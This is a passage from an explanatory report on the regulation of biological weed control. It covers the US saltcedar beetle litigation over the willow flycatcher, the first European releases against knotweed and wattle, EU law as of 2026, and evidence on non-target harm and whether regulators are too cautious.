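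APHIS decided against eradicating the beetles because it thought that eradication would be expensive, would probably fail and would harm other species, and that it could not do the job alone. The plan to spray release sites with insecticide might have worked in the first year or two, while the beetles were still close to their cages. APHIS later considered a quarantine but rejected it because the states were unlikely to cooperate and people would still move beetles within each state.

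### Two lawsuits

The Center for Biological Diversity and the Maricopa Audubon Society, an Arizona bird group, first sued on 27 March 2009. They wanted APHIS to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service again, now that the beetles had reached the nests. APHIS requested a new consultation that May, and the groups' lawyer said the case would be dismissed. The consultation led to the 2010 moratorium, which the Service agreed was unlikely to harm the flycatcher. But the consultation covered only the decision to end the 2005 programme, while the beetles on the Virgin River came from a site APHIS had approved in 1999.

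The groups sued again on 30 September 2013, arguing that APHIS should have done more than end the programme. The US District Court for the District of Nevada announced its ruling in 2016 and gave its reasons in July 2017. It rejected four of the five claims:

- **Jeopardy.** The groups argued that APHIS had failed to ensure that ending the programme without repairs would not jeopardise the bird. The court replied that APHIS had stopped a potentially harmful programme, and that state and local officials had moved the beetles.
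- **Consultation.** They argued that the new consultation should have covered all the releases since 1999. The court held that the agency had discretion over what to include.
- **Broken promises.** They argued that APHIS had not carried out the repairs it had promised. The court found that its promises covered only its own sites in the 2005 programme.
- **Outdated studies.** They argued that APHIS should have updated its environmental assessments. The court held that the duty to update applied only to full environmental impact statements, and only while some federal action remained to be taken.

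APHIS had therefore promised repairs in the north, where it expected no flycatchers, but was not required to make any on the Virgin River, where the nests were failing. It was also no longer required to study the effects of the releases, although the beetles were still spreading.

The groups won on a more general duty in section 7(a)(1) of the Endangered Species Act, which requires every federal agency to carry out programmes to conserve endangered species. The judge wrote that ending the releases "certainly did nothing to reverse or end the damage", so APHIS had to take further action to help the bird. The duty applied because the flycatcher is endangered, regardless of who caused the harm. If the beetles had ruined the nests of a common bird or the income of beekeepers who used saltcedar pollen, the groups could not have made this claim.

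### What the court order produced

On 19 June 2018 the US District Court for the District of Nevada gave APHIS 15 months to prepare a conservation programme, with a progress report every six months. The court's *Remedial Order* required APHIS to consider large-scale planting of willows and cottonwoods at threatened sites, mapping the vegetation and discouraging people from moving beetles within states, but left the choice of measures to the agency. APHIS also had to begin evaluating the beetle, its own former control agent, as a potential plant pest. The government appealed that August, according to Justia's *Center for Biological Diversit, et al v. George Perdue, et al* (2018), but APHIS went ahead with the work.

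In its *Environmental Assessment; Southwestern Willow Flycatcher Conservation Program* (October 2018), APHIS asked for comments on ten possible measures. The first was to fund restoration by other organisations or otherwise help with the "mass planting of native vegetation". By September 2019, the commitment was smaller. In the first year, APHIS would fund surveys of birds and beetles, an online collection of restoration research and habitat models based on satellite images. It might later pay for weed control at sites where partners were planting. APHIS explained that it manages no land and cannot tell anyone how to use land or water.

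APHIS never prepared a full environmental impact statement. In December 2019 it announced that the shorter assessment was enough because the conservation programme would have no significant environmental impact. That finding is plausible, since the programme consisted mostly of surveys, but the result is disappointing more than ten years after the beetles reached the nests.

The Agriculture Department's conservation service did more. Between October 2011 and September 2018, it paid landowners about $6 million to improve some 5,400 hectares of flycatcher habitat. Much of this work was not specifically riverside restoration, and APHIS could safely assume a riverside or wetland location for only about 230 hectares.

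### Would willows have protected the nests?

The programme's defenders argue that saltcedar was already harming the flycatcher. Dudley and colleagues say that about 90 per cent of nests are in native or mixed vegetation and that the birds avoid pure stands of saltcedar. They cite research showing that 21 of 25 saltcedar stands on the lower Colorado River burned within 15 years. A fire in July 2010 destroyed two flycatcher nests. When willows recovered at Elephant Butte reservoir in New Mexico, flycatcher numbers rose. *How Will Tamarisk Biocontrol Affect Wildlife*, by Dudley, Kuehn and colleagues, reports that six of 11 bird species on the Virgin River were less common in saltcedar than in mixed vegetation.

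This is good evidence that flycatchers benefit from willows, but weaker evidence that they benefit from losing saltcedar, because willows do not always replace it. On the main stem of the Colorado, willows grew more vigorously after the beetles arrived, but on the lower Humboldt another invasive weed, Russian knapweed, took over. Killing saltcedar does not change the conditions that favour it. Greg Beatty, a biologist at the Fish and Wildlife Service, told High Country News that dams, water diversion and overgrazing had created those conditions.

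Saltcedar may also be better habitat than the defenders suggest. In a long-term study in central Arizona, Sogge and others found no evidence that nesting in it reduced the flycatchers' health, survival or breeding success. They warned against applying this result to the bird's whole range, since they had studied only one location.

Replanting native vegetation could have allowed saltcedar control without depriving the flycatcher of habitat, at least where there was enough water and the soil was not too salty. The birds at St George moved into native vegetation when their saltcedar failed, and replanted willows on the Rio Grande provided good bird habitat after three years. But the beetles reached flycatcher nests within about two years of the 2006 release, so the planting would have had to begin before the release.

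The department had recognised this in 1997. Its proposal called for any necessary replanting to be done several years before the beetles were expected. But it left manual replanting to the agencies that managed each site, and the court found that APHIS itself had made no specific commitment. APHIS could have refused to permit any release until willows were growing near the nests most at risk. That would have been a much better safeguard than a geographic limit on releases, because the willows would have helped the birds even after someone took beetles past the limit.

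## Europe: the first licensed releases against weeds

In March 2010, three months before APHIS cancelled its saltcedar permits, the British government agreed to license the release of a Japanese insect against Japanese knotweed. This was the European Union's first licensed release of a foreign insect against a weed. Europe had already supplied Australia with the weevil that attacks Paterson's curse and North America with the beetles that eat purple loosestrife, but it had made very little use of biological control against its own weeds. The first two European cases suggest that the delay had more to do with the lack of a clear way to get a decision than with a strict test of harm.

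### Nobody's job to decide

No EU law deals specifically with insects and mites used as biological control agents. The EU's pesticide law, Regulation 1107/2009, doesn't cover them, so they fall under what the European Parliament's *Report on ensuring the faster registration and uptake of biological control agents* (2025) calls "diverse and fragmented national rules". The *Council Decision (EU) requesting the Commission to submit a study* (2021) found significant differences in how member states assess, use and market agents.

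*Risk to plant health in the EU territory of the intentional release* (2015), an opinion from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), explains that each member state regulates the introduction of foreign agents. But because an agent released against weeds feeds on plants, its risks also have to be assessed under EU plant-health law, which was written to keep pests out. American officials had the same difficulty with their plant-pest statutes, but they had an agency that issued permits. In Europe, a government could raise a proposed release with the other member states, and the European Commission could ask EFSA for advice. EFSA could not license releases, and no EU body had to answer an application by a fixed date.

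Fungi and other microbes fall under the pesticide regulation. The EU must first approve the active substance, and each country then authorises products that contain it. According to the Parliament's report, the total investment is €1.5 million to €4 million per substance, and a biocontrol agent can take 10 to 15 years to reach the market. A company may recover that money through sales, but a public programme that releases a rust fungus once and lets it spread on its own has no product to sell.

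### The knotweed psyllid in England

Japanese knotweed can grow more than a metre in three weeks. The Independent reported in 2009 that 186 species of insects and mites feed on it in its native range, none of which lived in Britain. It also cited a 2003 estimate that eradicating the plant nationally by conventional means would cost £1.56 billion. That figure reflects how widespread the weed was but is a poor measure of what an insect could save, because biological control does not eradicate weeds.

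Scientists at the research organisation CABI spent five years looking for an agent against Japanese knotweed and chose *Aphalara itadori*, a psyllid that sucks the plant's sap. The Ecologist's *Japanese knotweed* describes no-choice tests followed by choice tests. In both, the researchers recorded where females laid their eggs. If females laid eggs on another species, the researchers checked whether the young could develop there.

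The scientists tested 87 kinds of plant besides the target, including its close relatives, ornamentals and important crops. According to a government announcement on Wired-Gov, only a few closely related knotweeds, none of them native, were potential hosts in Britain. This made the psyllid a fairly easy first case, because a regulator had little reason to ask how much harm to a native plant would be acceptable.

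England already had a law that could apply, the Wildlife and Countryside Act 1981, which requires a licence to release a foreign animal into the wild. A University of Hertfordshire database lists the psyllid as approved under that Act, subject to a licence from the environment department, Defra, and records the pesticide regulation as not applicable. Independent scientists reviewed the research, as did the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment, which mostly advises on genetically modified organisms.

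The government then consulted the public in summer 2009. The European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), a regional body that advises governments on plant health, reports that 42 respondents supported the release and 20 opposed it. Officials also held a workshop on the objections. Beckett, a consultant who attended, recalls in *Fera Japanese Knotweed* that people sent in further arguments afterwards. His firm works on knotweed, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. As in the United States, objectors could supply evidence but not veto the release.

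The minister announced the decision on 9 March 2010, about eight months after the consultation opened. According to EPPO, releases would begin at a few secret sites, where observers would monitor the insects and have contingency measures ready in case they behaved unexpectedly. BBC News (2010) added that the sites would be isolated and contain certain British plants as well as knotweed, presumably so that observers could check whether the psyllid attacked those plants too.

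This was a more careful start than the saltcedar programme's, partly because secrecy made it harder for anyone to collect the insects and move them elsewhere, as officials had done in Utah.

The psyllids proved hard to keep alive. The programme released them at three sites in 2010 and at eight in total in England and Wales over the following years. Some survived the winter, but they did not become numerous enough to suppress the weed. The climate may have been partly to blame, since American researchers later asked to release a different strain that they thought would suit their own climate better. Britain's regulators had established that the psyllid was very unlikely to do harm, but host testing could not predict whether it would control the weed.

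### The gall wasp in Portugal

Long-leaved wattle, *Acacia longifolia*, is an Australian shrub that people planted in Portugal to stabilise sand dunes. It now crowds out native plants along the coast and is spreading inland. The proposed agent was *Trichilogaster acaciaelongifoliae*, an Australian wasp that lays its eggs in the plant's buds. The buds swell into growths called galls, and the plant produces less seed.

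Portugal had better evidence than most first-time users of an agent. South Africa had released the wasp in 1982 and 1983, and it had spread throughout the wattle's range there and reduced the seed set of affected plants by up to 95 per cent. Researchers at the University of Coimbra also tested 40 other plant species. Females laid eggs on three of them in no-choice tests, but follow-up trials and field surveys suggested that galls would not form on those species in the wild.

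The researchers applied to the Portuguese authorities in 2011, and Portugal told the European Commission about the proposal. The member states discussed it in their plant-health committee and agreed with the Commission to ask EFSA for advice. According to Jeger, Pautasso and colleagues (2016), this was the first time EFSA's plant-health panel had assessed an agent to control an invasive plant.

The panel had no procedure for assessing biological control agents (BCAs), so it used its method for assessing pests and replaced "pest" with "BCA" throughout. It left out the usual question of whether the organism would enter the EU, because the introduction would be deliberate. It kept a scale designed for damage to crops, so it rated the wasp's expected suppression of the wattle as a "massive" consequence, even though this was the purpose of the release.

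| Question | EFSA's rating | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Will the wasp establish in the Portuguese dunes? | Moderately likely | Medium |
| Will it spread naturally beyond them? | Moderately likely | Medium |
| How much will it affect the invasive wattle? | Massively | Medium |
| How much will it affect trade in ornamental wattles? | Moderately | Medium |
| How much will it affect other plants? | Slightly | Low, with two exceptions |

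The exceptions were another wattle and *Cytisus striatus*, a broom, and the panel wanted further investigation of both. In South Africa, the wasp had also formed galls on two other trees when its population peaked, but a local researcher told EFSA that nobody had seen this since, which fits the pattern of spillover attack.

Some of the possible losses were outside Portugal. The wasp also attacks *Acacia floribunda*, which nobody had reported in Portugal but which nurseries grow on a small scale in France, Greece and Italy. EFSA thought that these growers could switch to other wattles. It also rated spread from northern Portugal into Galicia, in Spain, as likely, and considered whether people might move the wasp without permission. EFSA assessed these risks to other countries before the release, which is more than ISPM 3 requires and much more than was done for Mexico before the Caribbean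 islands released the cactus moth.

EFSA did not weigh the benefits against the harms. It advised monitoring, planting test plants to detect unexpected attacks, and taking care to prevent accidental releases, but saw no need for other safeguards. It left the decision to the authorities.

Portugal permitted the release in July 2015, four months after EFSA adopted its opinion, and researchers released the wasp at eight coastal sites late that year. The main doubt was whether wasps from the southern hemisphere would emerge in the right season, since adults have about three days to find buds of the right size. Between April and July 2016, researchers found 56 galls at four of the sites. Some females had found suitable buds, but there were too few galls to tell whether the wasp would persist or reduce the wattle's seed production.

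### A strict test or a missing route?

In these two cases, regulators did not refuse the agents or demand far more evidence than other countries did. This suggests that a strict test of harm did not cause Europe's delay.

| | Psyllid, England | Gall wasp, Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Other plants tested | 87 | 40 |
| Outside scientific review | Independent scientists and a government advisory committee | EFSA |
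| Time to a decision | About 8 months from the start of public consultation | About 4 years from the application |
| Conditions or advice | Few isolated sites, monitoring, contingency measures | Monitoring, test plants, careful release |

The periods begin at different stages, so the sixfold difference overstates how much faster the English process was. Still, EFSA's scientific assessment took at most 15 months of Portugal's four years, since EFSA registered the Commission's question in 2014 and adopted its answer on 19 March 2015. The rest was spent mainly on working out who should assess the wasp and then on granting the permit. By comparison, New Zealand's statutory time limits for a whole application add up to 100 working days.

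England is weaker evidence that the lack of an approval route delayed releases, because the 1981 Act had been available for almost 30 years before anyone used it for a weed agent. Part of the reason may be that no one had funded the research. But an untested procedure also discourages funders, since five years of work may end with an application that no official knows how to handle. Researchers may also have held back because they expected a refusal. If so, a strict test could have caused delay without any recorded refusals.

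A clear approval route doesn't guarantee a quick decision. The United States had been issuing permits for weed agents for decades, yet USDA's assessment of the same insect, *Field Release of the Knotweed Psyllid Aphalara itadori*, is dated January 2020, almost ten years after England's decision. On balance, the lack of a route explains Portugal's delay well and probably explains part of the longer European delay, but two cases are too few to establish how much.

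An official who has no duty to decide on an application has little reason to, since a harmful release attracts more blame than a weed left to spread. New Zealand's EPA can refuse an agent for lack of information, but it must give its reasons in writing, so the applicant at least knows which tests to run.

### EPPO's decision scheme

EPPO has tried to give national authorities a common method. In 2012 a survey found that rules on introducing agents differed significantly between countries in the EPPO region, and in 2018 EPPO approved its *Decision-support scheme for import and release of biological control agents*. The scheme is a sequence of questions, most with a yes or no answer that determines the next question. An authority can apply it to part of a country, a whole country or the entire region.

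The scheme has a short version and a full version. When a company wants to sell a predatory mite for use in greenhouses, for example, an assessor using the short version first checks that the species has been reliably identified, then asks whether it could survive and breed outdoors for more than a year. If it could not, and could not shelter in greenhouses either, the scheme recommends release. If it could establish, the assessor asks whether it would disperse and whether it might unacceptably harm other species.

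Even if the mite would cause environmental harm, the scheme recommends release if the environmental benefits are likely to "significantly exceed" that harm. This is close to the Australian test, and the short version has no list like New Zealand's of harms that no benefit can outweigh. But it counts only environmental effects, so it would include a reduction in pesticide use as a benefit but not an increase in a farmer's income.

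The assessor can skip comparing benefits and harms only after finding that any harm is unlikely, limited and transient. Harm that might be permanent must be weighed against the benefits even if it is improbable.

Agents for classical control of weeds always get the full assessment. If the answer remains uncertain, the scheme identifies what further information and research the authority needs. EPPO also advises researchers and regulators to agree early on the evidence required, which would have helped in Portugal. The scheme also fills the gap in EFSA's 2015 opinion by requiring a comparison of benefits and harms. But it is only guidance, so it cannot make an authority use it or set a deadline for the result.

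### EU law in late 2026

In June 2021 the member states asked the Commission to study the rules on invertebrate agents and, if appropriate, propose a law (Council of the EU, *Council Decision (EU) 2021/1102*, 2021). The Commission delivered the study, which covered all 27 national approaches, in December 2022. Insects and mites were still under national rules when the Parliament's committees reported in November 2025.

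In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the law on biological control as part of Omnibus X, a package of amendments to food and feed safety laws. The package would create a legal category of "biocontrol substance". The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists microbes, pheromones, plant extracts and synthetic copies of natural substances in this category, but no insects or mites. Inf'OGM, a French organisation that follows policy on genetically modified organisms, concluded that the proposed definition excludes ladybirds and parasitic wasps. The psyllid and the gall wasp would therefore not have benefited.

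A fungus could benefit considerably from the proposal. National authorities take an average of three years and 274 days to draft their assessments of biocontrol substances. Under the proposal, they would have to give these substances priority, and applicants could ask EFSA to do the initial assessment instead. A country could provisionally authorise a product after a favourable first assessment, before the EU had approved the substance. If a country missed the deadline for recognising another country's authorisation, the authorisation would count as granted.

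These are reasonable ways to speed up the approval of a spray that breaks down within weeks, but they are riskier for a living fungus that can establish and spread. The Parliament's committees wanted provisional authorisations to be withdrawn if new data showed an unacceptable risk, but withdrawal only stops further sales and cannot remove a fungus already in the wild. Under the rule on missed deadlines, a microbe would also be approved if officials did not respond, whereas an insect usually stays in quarantine if they do not respond.

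The package is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 30 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026). Boursorama's *Pesticides* (2026) reports that in November the Parliament postponed its vote until 2027, after 52 learned societies and medical organisations warned of health risks. Much of the opposition concerns chemical pesticides, because the package would also end the periodic renewal of approvals for most active substances. In *X Marks The Spot*, Thin (2026), a critic of the package, quotes a source in Brussels who complains that bundling so many changes together makes any one of them hard to stop. For biological control, though, the bundling has caused a delay, because faster approval of microbes now has to wait for the argument over chemicals.

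The Parliament has also asked the Commission to consider a separate law on biological control, which could cover insects and mites. The Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament resolution of 25 November 2025* (2026) that any thinking about a separate law should wait until the omnibus measures were fully in force and had been evaluated. With the vote delayed to 2027, that evaluation is probably several years away. Until then, a researcher who wants to release a promising insect will still have to find out who can approve it in each country.

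## What follow-up has found, and whether regulators are too cautious

The British government planned to monitor its first release against a weed, and EFSA advised Portugal to do the same. Most agents released elsewhere have been monitored less closely. Biological control scientists often cite the agents' safety record as a reason to approve them more readily, but the reliability of that record depends on how well people have checked for harm after release.

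### Who checks, and for how long

Most approval laws leave monitoring to whoever is willing to pay for it. Australia's Biological Control Act does not require monitoring. New Zealand's EPA can require it for a conditional release but not for a full one. APHIS approved the garlic mustard weevil with a monitoring plan that it may have no power to enforce.

In 2003 the Radcliffe review of research quarantine in Australia looked briefly at biological control and decided that it needed a separate study. Ferrar, Forno and Yen found in *Report of the Review of the Management of Biosecurity Risks* (2004) that funders favoured monitoring but were reluctant to pay for it. Grants usually lasted a few years, while an agent's effects might take ten years or more to appear. Several researchers said they lacked the money to check for effects on other species.

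Australian regulators had also recently approved several agents they expected to slightly damage relatives of the target. Only fieldwork could confirm that the damage stayed slight. Ferrar and colleagues recommended that every project budget include enough money to monitor both the target and other species, but did not propose making this a permit condition.

Delfosse, who worked for the US Department of Agriculture, called it unethical to release agents without monitoring them and thought monitoring was the most neglected part of biological control, particularly in the United States. His department's research agency had by then adopted a stricter policy for its own weed projects. The agency would plan each project to last at least 20 years, monitor the target weed, and study the species that host tests had identified as at risk. The policy did not bind universities or states. In 2014 Hinz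 and colleagues proposed writing monitoring into the release permit, which would cover everyone.

Few countries know how many of their agents have been checked after release. In their global review, Hinz and colleagues report that systematic surveys of the plants most at risk are "still rare", and that many records of attack began as chance observations. They think the most thorough work has probably been done in New Zealand, where researchers had surveyed 33 of the 50 weed agents released by 2008. They could find no equivalent figure for any other region.

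Monitoring is also less useful if nobody has decided what result would require action. None of the approval laws described so far sets a threshold, such as the share of a native plant's seed that an agent may destroy before officials stop distributing the agent. The US Endangered Species Act comes closest, but only for listed species, where harm can lead to a new consultation, as it did for the flycatcher.

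### The thistle weevil

The best-documented damage to a native plant came from *Rhinocyllus conicus*, a Eurasian weevil whose larvae feed inside thistle flower heads. American programmes began releasing it in the late 1960s against musk thistle, an invasive pasture weed. *Nontarget Effects—The Achilles’ Heel of Biological Control?* (Louda, Pemberton and colleagues, 2003) describes what scientists knew at the time.

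In Europe the weevil used seven of the nine species surveyed in musk thistle's genus and four of 17 in *Cirsium*, a related genus with more than 90 species in North America. Testers offered adult weevils the leaves of only one North American species, and tested egg-laying and larval growth only on European thistles. The weevil completed its development on both European *Cirsium* species tested, although the new adults were about 10 per cent smaller than their parents. The scientists expected no major harm to native thistles because the weevil preferred musk thistle, its larvae survived less well on *Cirsium*, and the native species grew sparsely.

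According to Delfosse, the 1967 application stated clearly that the weevil would probably develop on native thistles, and American and Canadian reviewers unanimously accepted the risk. Some ranchers saw damage to native thistles as a bonus. Delfosse argues that it is unfair to judge the decision by later values. That is a reasonable defence, but the reviewers had very little evidence of how large the harm might be.

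Researchers had found the weevil on several native thistles by the mid-1970s, according to a history in Isaacson and Brookes. Surveys in California later found it on 17 native species, three of them rare. Some weevils from native thistles were larger than those from musk thistle, contrary to what the tests had suggested. But nobody had yet measured whether the native plants were declining.

That evidence came from Nebraska, where the ecologist Svata Louda was already studying native thistles on sand prairie. The weevil arrived there in 1993, although no musk thistle or other foreign thistle grew at the sites. By 1996 it had reduced the seed production of the native Platte thistle by a further 86 per cent. The number of Platte thistles in the study plots then fell sharply, as did the number of native flies of a species that feeds in the same flower heads. Louda and others published the first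 results in *Science* in 1997.

Louda's study was unusually informative because it included years of data from before the weevil arrived. Earlier experiments at the sites had shown that insects feeding on the flowers limited the number of seedlings and mature plants. Losing seed was therefore likely to reduce the population, and the weevil is a more convincing explanation for the decline than an alternative such as a few dry years. The study could not establish how Platte thistle was faring across its whole range.

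APHIS let people move the weevil freely between states until August 2000, when it removed the species from its list of pre-approved insects. The removal came about 30 years after the first release and 25 years after the first reports of attacks on native thistles. Even a 20-year monitoring plan that began in 1969 would have ended before the weevil reached Louda's plots.

Better tests did not prevent a similar mistake with *Larinus planus*, another European thistle weevil, which had reached the United States by accident. In tests reported in 1990, it laid eggs on two native thistles, but no new adults emerged. The researcher concluded that the weevil was unlikely to form large populations on native species. State and federal agencies then distributed it in six western states, apparently without a formal review by the Technical Advisory Group.

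In 1999 researchers found the weevil in Colorado on Tracy's thistle, an uncommon native plant. It had destroyed 75 per cent of the main seed-producing flower heads. They found no sign of it on nearby Canada thistle, the weed it was supposed to control.

### How often agents do serious harm

Louda and colleagues chose ten cases in which someone had measured the harm, so their review cannot show how common harm is. Two global reviews have tried to estimate this for agents released against weeds. The earlier one, *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014), graded each recorded attack on a five-step scale adapted from New Zealand's risk assessments.

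| Level | Effect on the other plant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Occasional feeding; the agent rarely develops | A gorse moth on a related weed |
| Minor | Seasonal damage to fewer than half the plants, which recover | The St John's wort beetle on a native relative |
| Moderate | The agent sustains itself on the plant and reduces reproduction across a population | A rosette-feeding weevil on a native thistle, though the evidence is uncertain |
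| Major | A readily detectable effect on the population | *Rhinocyllus* on Platte thistle |
| Massive | Rapid decline and possible loss of the species | The cactus moth on Florida's semaphore cactus |

Of 512 agents released by May 2012, 43 had attacked plants other than their targets, and four had done significant harm: the cactus moth and three thistle weevils, including *Rhinocyllus* and *Larinus*. Harm counted as significant only if it was moderate or worse, which in practice meant that a plant population was declining. This threshold is sensible because a few chewed leaves matter much less than a shrinking population.

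Hinz and colleagues searched more widely, using theses, unpublished reports and researchers' own accounts as well as earlier reviews. They found that 60 of 457 agents released by 2008, or 13 per cent, had attacked native or useful plants in the field. Only *Rhinocyllus* and *Larinus* appeared able to reduce whole populations of a native plant. Hinz and colleagues treated the cactus moth's invasion of Florida separately because nobody had deliberately released it there. Both reviews put serious direct harm at less than 1 per cent of agents.

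Many attacks were temporary. Hinz and colleagues identified 132 cases, of which 14 per cent were collateral damage, 44 per cent were spillover and 33 per cent were sustained attack. They knew of no spillover attack that had reduced a plant population, but few researchers had looked for such an effect.

One good study followed a weevil released in Canada in 1997 against houndstongue, a rangeland weed. Researchers monitored a native relative of the weed for three years at sites with and without houndstongue. The weevil's attacks on the native plant did not persist where houndstongue was absent. A population model predicted that the weevil would cause houndstongue to decline but not the native plant. These findings are much stronger evidence of safety than an absence of complaints.

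These figures do not cover agents released against insect pests, which have often had less testing. Louda and colleagues report that observers in Hawaii had recorded attacks on native species by 7 per cent of 59 introduced predators and 10 per cent of 115 introduced parasitoids, which are insects whose young develop in or on another insect and kill it.

### How well tests predicted the attacks

According to Hinz and colleagues, scientists predicted or could have predicted 70 of the 132 cases from evidence available before release. In 58 of the other 62, nobody had tested the plant. Only four cases involved a plant that testers had examined and judged safe.

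One of the four, the gall wasp that Portugal later used, attacked a commercially useful wattle in South Africa. Another, a beetle that feeds on broom seeds, also attacked tree lucerne, a useful shrub. In both cases, testers had relied on choice tests alone. These tests can miss a risk because a seed-feeder may emerge in the field when its usual host has no suitable seeds. Hinz and colleagues therefore recommend using no-choice tests to find out what an agent can eat. This is compatible with their earlier complaint that APHIS, the American regulator, gave these tests too much weight when deciding on a release.

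The figure of four errors in more than 1,500 releases leaves out tests that detected a risk but understated it. Hinz and colleagues identify 21 such cases, nearly all involving thistle weevils in North America. Evidence from before release was available in 74 of the 132 cases, and in 25 of those it either missed the attack or underestimated its extent. That third is not an error rate for all tests, because it excludes agents that never attacked a non-target species. But it does show that the tests were weakest at predicting how much damage an agent would do, which was the question that mattered most for *Rhinocyllus*.

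### Why the record probably understates harm

The number of weed control agents known to attack plants other than their targets has risen as researchers have looked harder. In 2005 Delfosse cited a count of eight out of more than 350 agents. Suckling and Sforza found 43, and Hinz and colleagues found 60. Most of the increase cannot come from newer agents, because the attacks that Suckling and Sforza graded were by agents released between 1902 and 2001. Part of it comes from counting more kinds of damage, since the reviews used different definitions.

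Eight of New Zealand's 50 agents, or 16 per cent, are known to attack plants other than their targets. Researchers have surveyed 33 of the 50, and the eight make up 24 per cent of those. The lower figure may therefore understate the problem, and countries with fewer surveys may be missing more of these attacks.

Both global reviews also include agents that never established, which could not have done lasting harm. Suckling and Sforza cite an establishment rate of about 61 per cent for weed agents. At that rate, the 60 agents found by Hinz and colleagues would be about 22 per cent of those that established, and the four harmful agents in Suckling and Sforza's review would be about 1.3 per cent. Serious harm still looks rare, but more common than in the headline figures.

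Suckling and Sforza acknowledge that most programmes lack follow-up studies, but argue that someone would probably have noticed if a plant population had declined. Hinz and colleagues make a similar argument about rare plants in the countries that use biological control most. This is plausible for a well-known plant near a university, but less convincing for an obscure one on remote land. Even after *Rhinocyllus* was first seen on native thistles, about 20 years passed before anyone measured its effect on their numbers. Louda could measure the decline only because she had already been counting the plants.

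Indirect harm is even easier to miss. Hinz and colleagues left it out because few studies exist. Suckling and Sforza found four cases that might be moderate or worse, but considered two of them hypothetical, including the loss of the flycatcher's nesting trees. They found no published evidence that defoliation caused nests to fail, although most nests in one defoliated area failed in 2009.

After a beetle brought St John's wort under control in the United States, other weeds increased in some places. One was yellow starthistle, and scientists then had to find a different insect to control it.

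### The case for approving more

According to Isaacson and Brookes, Louda's findings led some critics to call for a ban on foreign agents. Many practitioners believe regulators have since become too strict. Approval takes about two years through Australia's ordinary route, compared with five to ten in the United States.

Australia's system shows that a country can give many reviewers a veto and still decide quickly, provided they have to answer by a deadline. When Ferrar and colleagues reviewed the system in 2004, officials sent each application to 21 reviewers, most of them in federal, state and territory agencies, who had 40 working days to reply. If one reviewer maintained an objection that the applicant could not resolve, the agent stayed in quarantine.

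American decisions can also look inconsistent. The beetle *Gratiana boliviana* controls tropical soda apple in Florida and proved harmless to eggplant crops. Researchers then proposed releasing its relative *Gratiana graminea*, which looked slightly safer in tests. It laid an average of 86 eggs on the weed and 0.1 on eggplant, and its larvae did not develop on eggplant. According to Hinz and colleagues, the Technical Advisory Group still recommended against releasing it.

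Regulators elsewhere might reject some past successes too. A 2011 study concluded that New Zealand would not approve the beetles it released against St John's wort under current rules, even though there was no evidence that the beetles had reduced populations of the weed's native relatives. According to Landcare Research, researchers abandoned a promising insect because tests suggested it might damage kōwhai, a native tree. Nobody can tell whether it would have done so in the wild.

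Meanwhile, Cullen and colleagues estimate that weeds cost Australia about $7.1 billion a year, mostly in agriculture. While they wait for a new agent, farmers and land managers use herbicides and machinery, which can also kill native plants. But only part of the national cost comes from weeds that a new agent could suppress, so the total is a poor measure of the losses caused by slow approval.

Falling numbers of releases are weaker evidence of excessive caution. In Australia, releases peaked in the 1990s and fell sharply after 2000, but the number of full-time scientists working on weed biological control also fell, from 33 in the early 1990s to 7.5 in 2013. Activity recovered when funding did, and by 2020–2022 another 25 agents had permission for release, were awaiting a decision or were being tested. Reduced funding probably explains much of the Australian decline, and may explain declines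 elsewhere.

### The case for caution

Strict regulation may be part of the reason for the good safety record. Only 1 per cent of agents first released between 1991 and 2008 caused sustained attack, compared with 12 per cent of those released before 1960. Hinz and colleagues say that better testing, stricter rules or both could explain the improvement. The newer agents have also had less time to spread and cause harm.

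Test results for the agents that regulators and researchers rejected would be useful evidence, but McFadyen notes that scientists often do not publish them. The safety record therefore covers only the agents that passed, and it cannot show what would have happened if regulators had approved the others.

Delay also does harm only if the agent would have worked. A review summarised by EPPO found that biological control had achieved some control of 66 per cent of the weeds it targeted worldwide, but the supporting studies are often weak. Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* describes a separate review of more than 425 papers, led by Kayri Havens. Fewer than 3 per cent of the studies were designed well enough to detect a decline in the weed and also found that the insect had a measurable effect. Many of the others could not have detected success, so this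 does not mean that 97 per cent of agents failed, but it does mean that applicants often have little good evidence for the benefits they promise.

Some harm is also worse than a delay of any plausible length, because a regulator can release a safe insect later but cannot reverse the extinction of a thistle. Delay can sometimes cause permanent losses too. If the weed is crowding out the last population of a rare plant, for example, refusing the agent is no longer the cautious choice.

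### When more testing is worth the wait

Delfosse's idea of quasi-option value implies that waiting is useful only if the regulator learns something. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much the regulator would have to learn.

Suppose an agent would bring benefits of $10 million a year for 30 years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, these are worth about $154 million on the day of release. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the agent does $2 billion of permanent harm, the expected harm is $40 million. Releasing the agent now therefore has an expected net benefit of about $114 million.

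The regulator could instead require five more years of tests. Counting benefits and harm from the release date, everything then happens five years later, so each dollar is worth only 1 ÷ 1.05⁵, or 78.4 cents, today. Let *c* be the share of harmful agents that the extra tests would catch. Catching them reduces the expected harm to 40 × (1 − *c*). It also gives up the benefits those agents would have brought, which are worth about 3*c*. The value of waiting, in millions of dollars, is therefore:

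0.784 × [154 − 3*c* − 40 × (1 − *c*)] = 0.784 × (114 + 37*c*)

This exceeds 114 only if *c* is more than about 0.85, so the tests must catch more than about 85 per cent of harmful agents to justify the wait. The calculation assumes that benefits continue even if the agent does harm, and it leaves out the cost of the tests. The next table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Chance of harm | Size of harm | Extra testing | Share of harmful agents the tests must catch |
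|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 billion | 5 years | About 85% |
| 2% | $5 billion | 5 years | About 15% |
| 2% | $2 billion | 1 year | About 15% |
| 0.4% | $5 billion | 5 years | Even perfect tests would not justify the wait |

Raising the harm from $2 billion to $5 billion greatly strengthens the case for testing first. An immediate release is then worth only $54 million, so the regulator gives up less by waiting, and each harmful agent that the tests catch saves more. But nobody knows whether losing a native thistle should be valued at $2 billion, $5 billion or some other amount, so two regulators could agree on the biology and still reach opposite decisions. Under New Zealand's minimum standards, the committee does not have to price such a loss if it thinks the harm is likely, but a 2 per cent chance is too low to count as likely.

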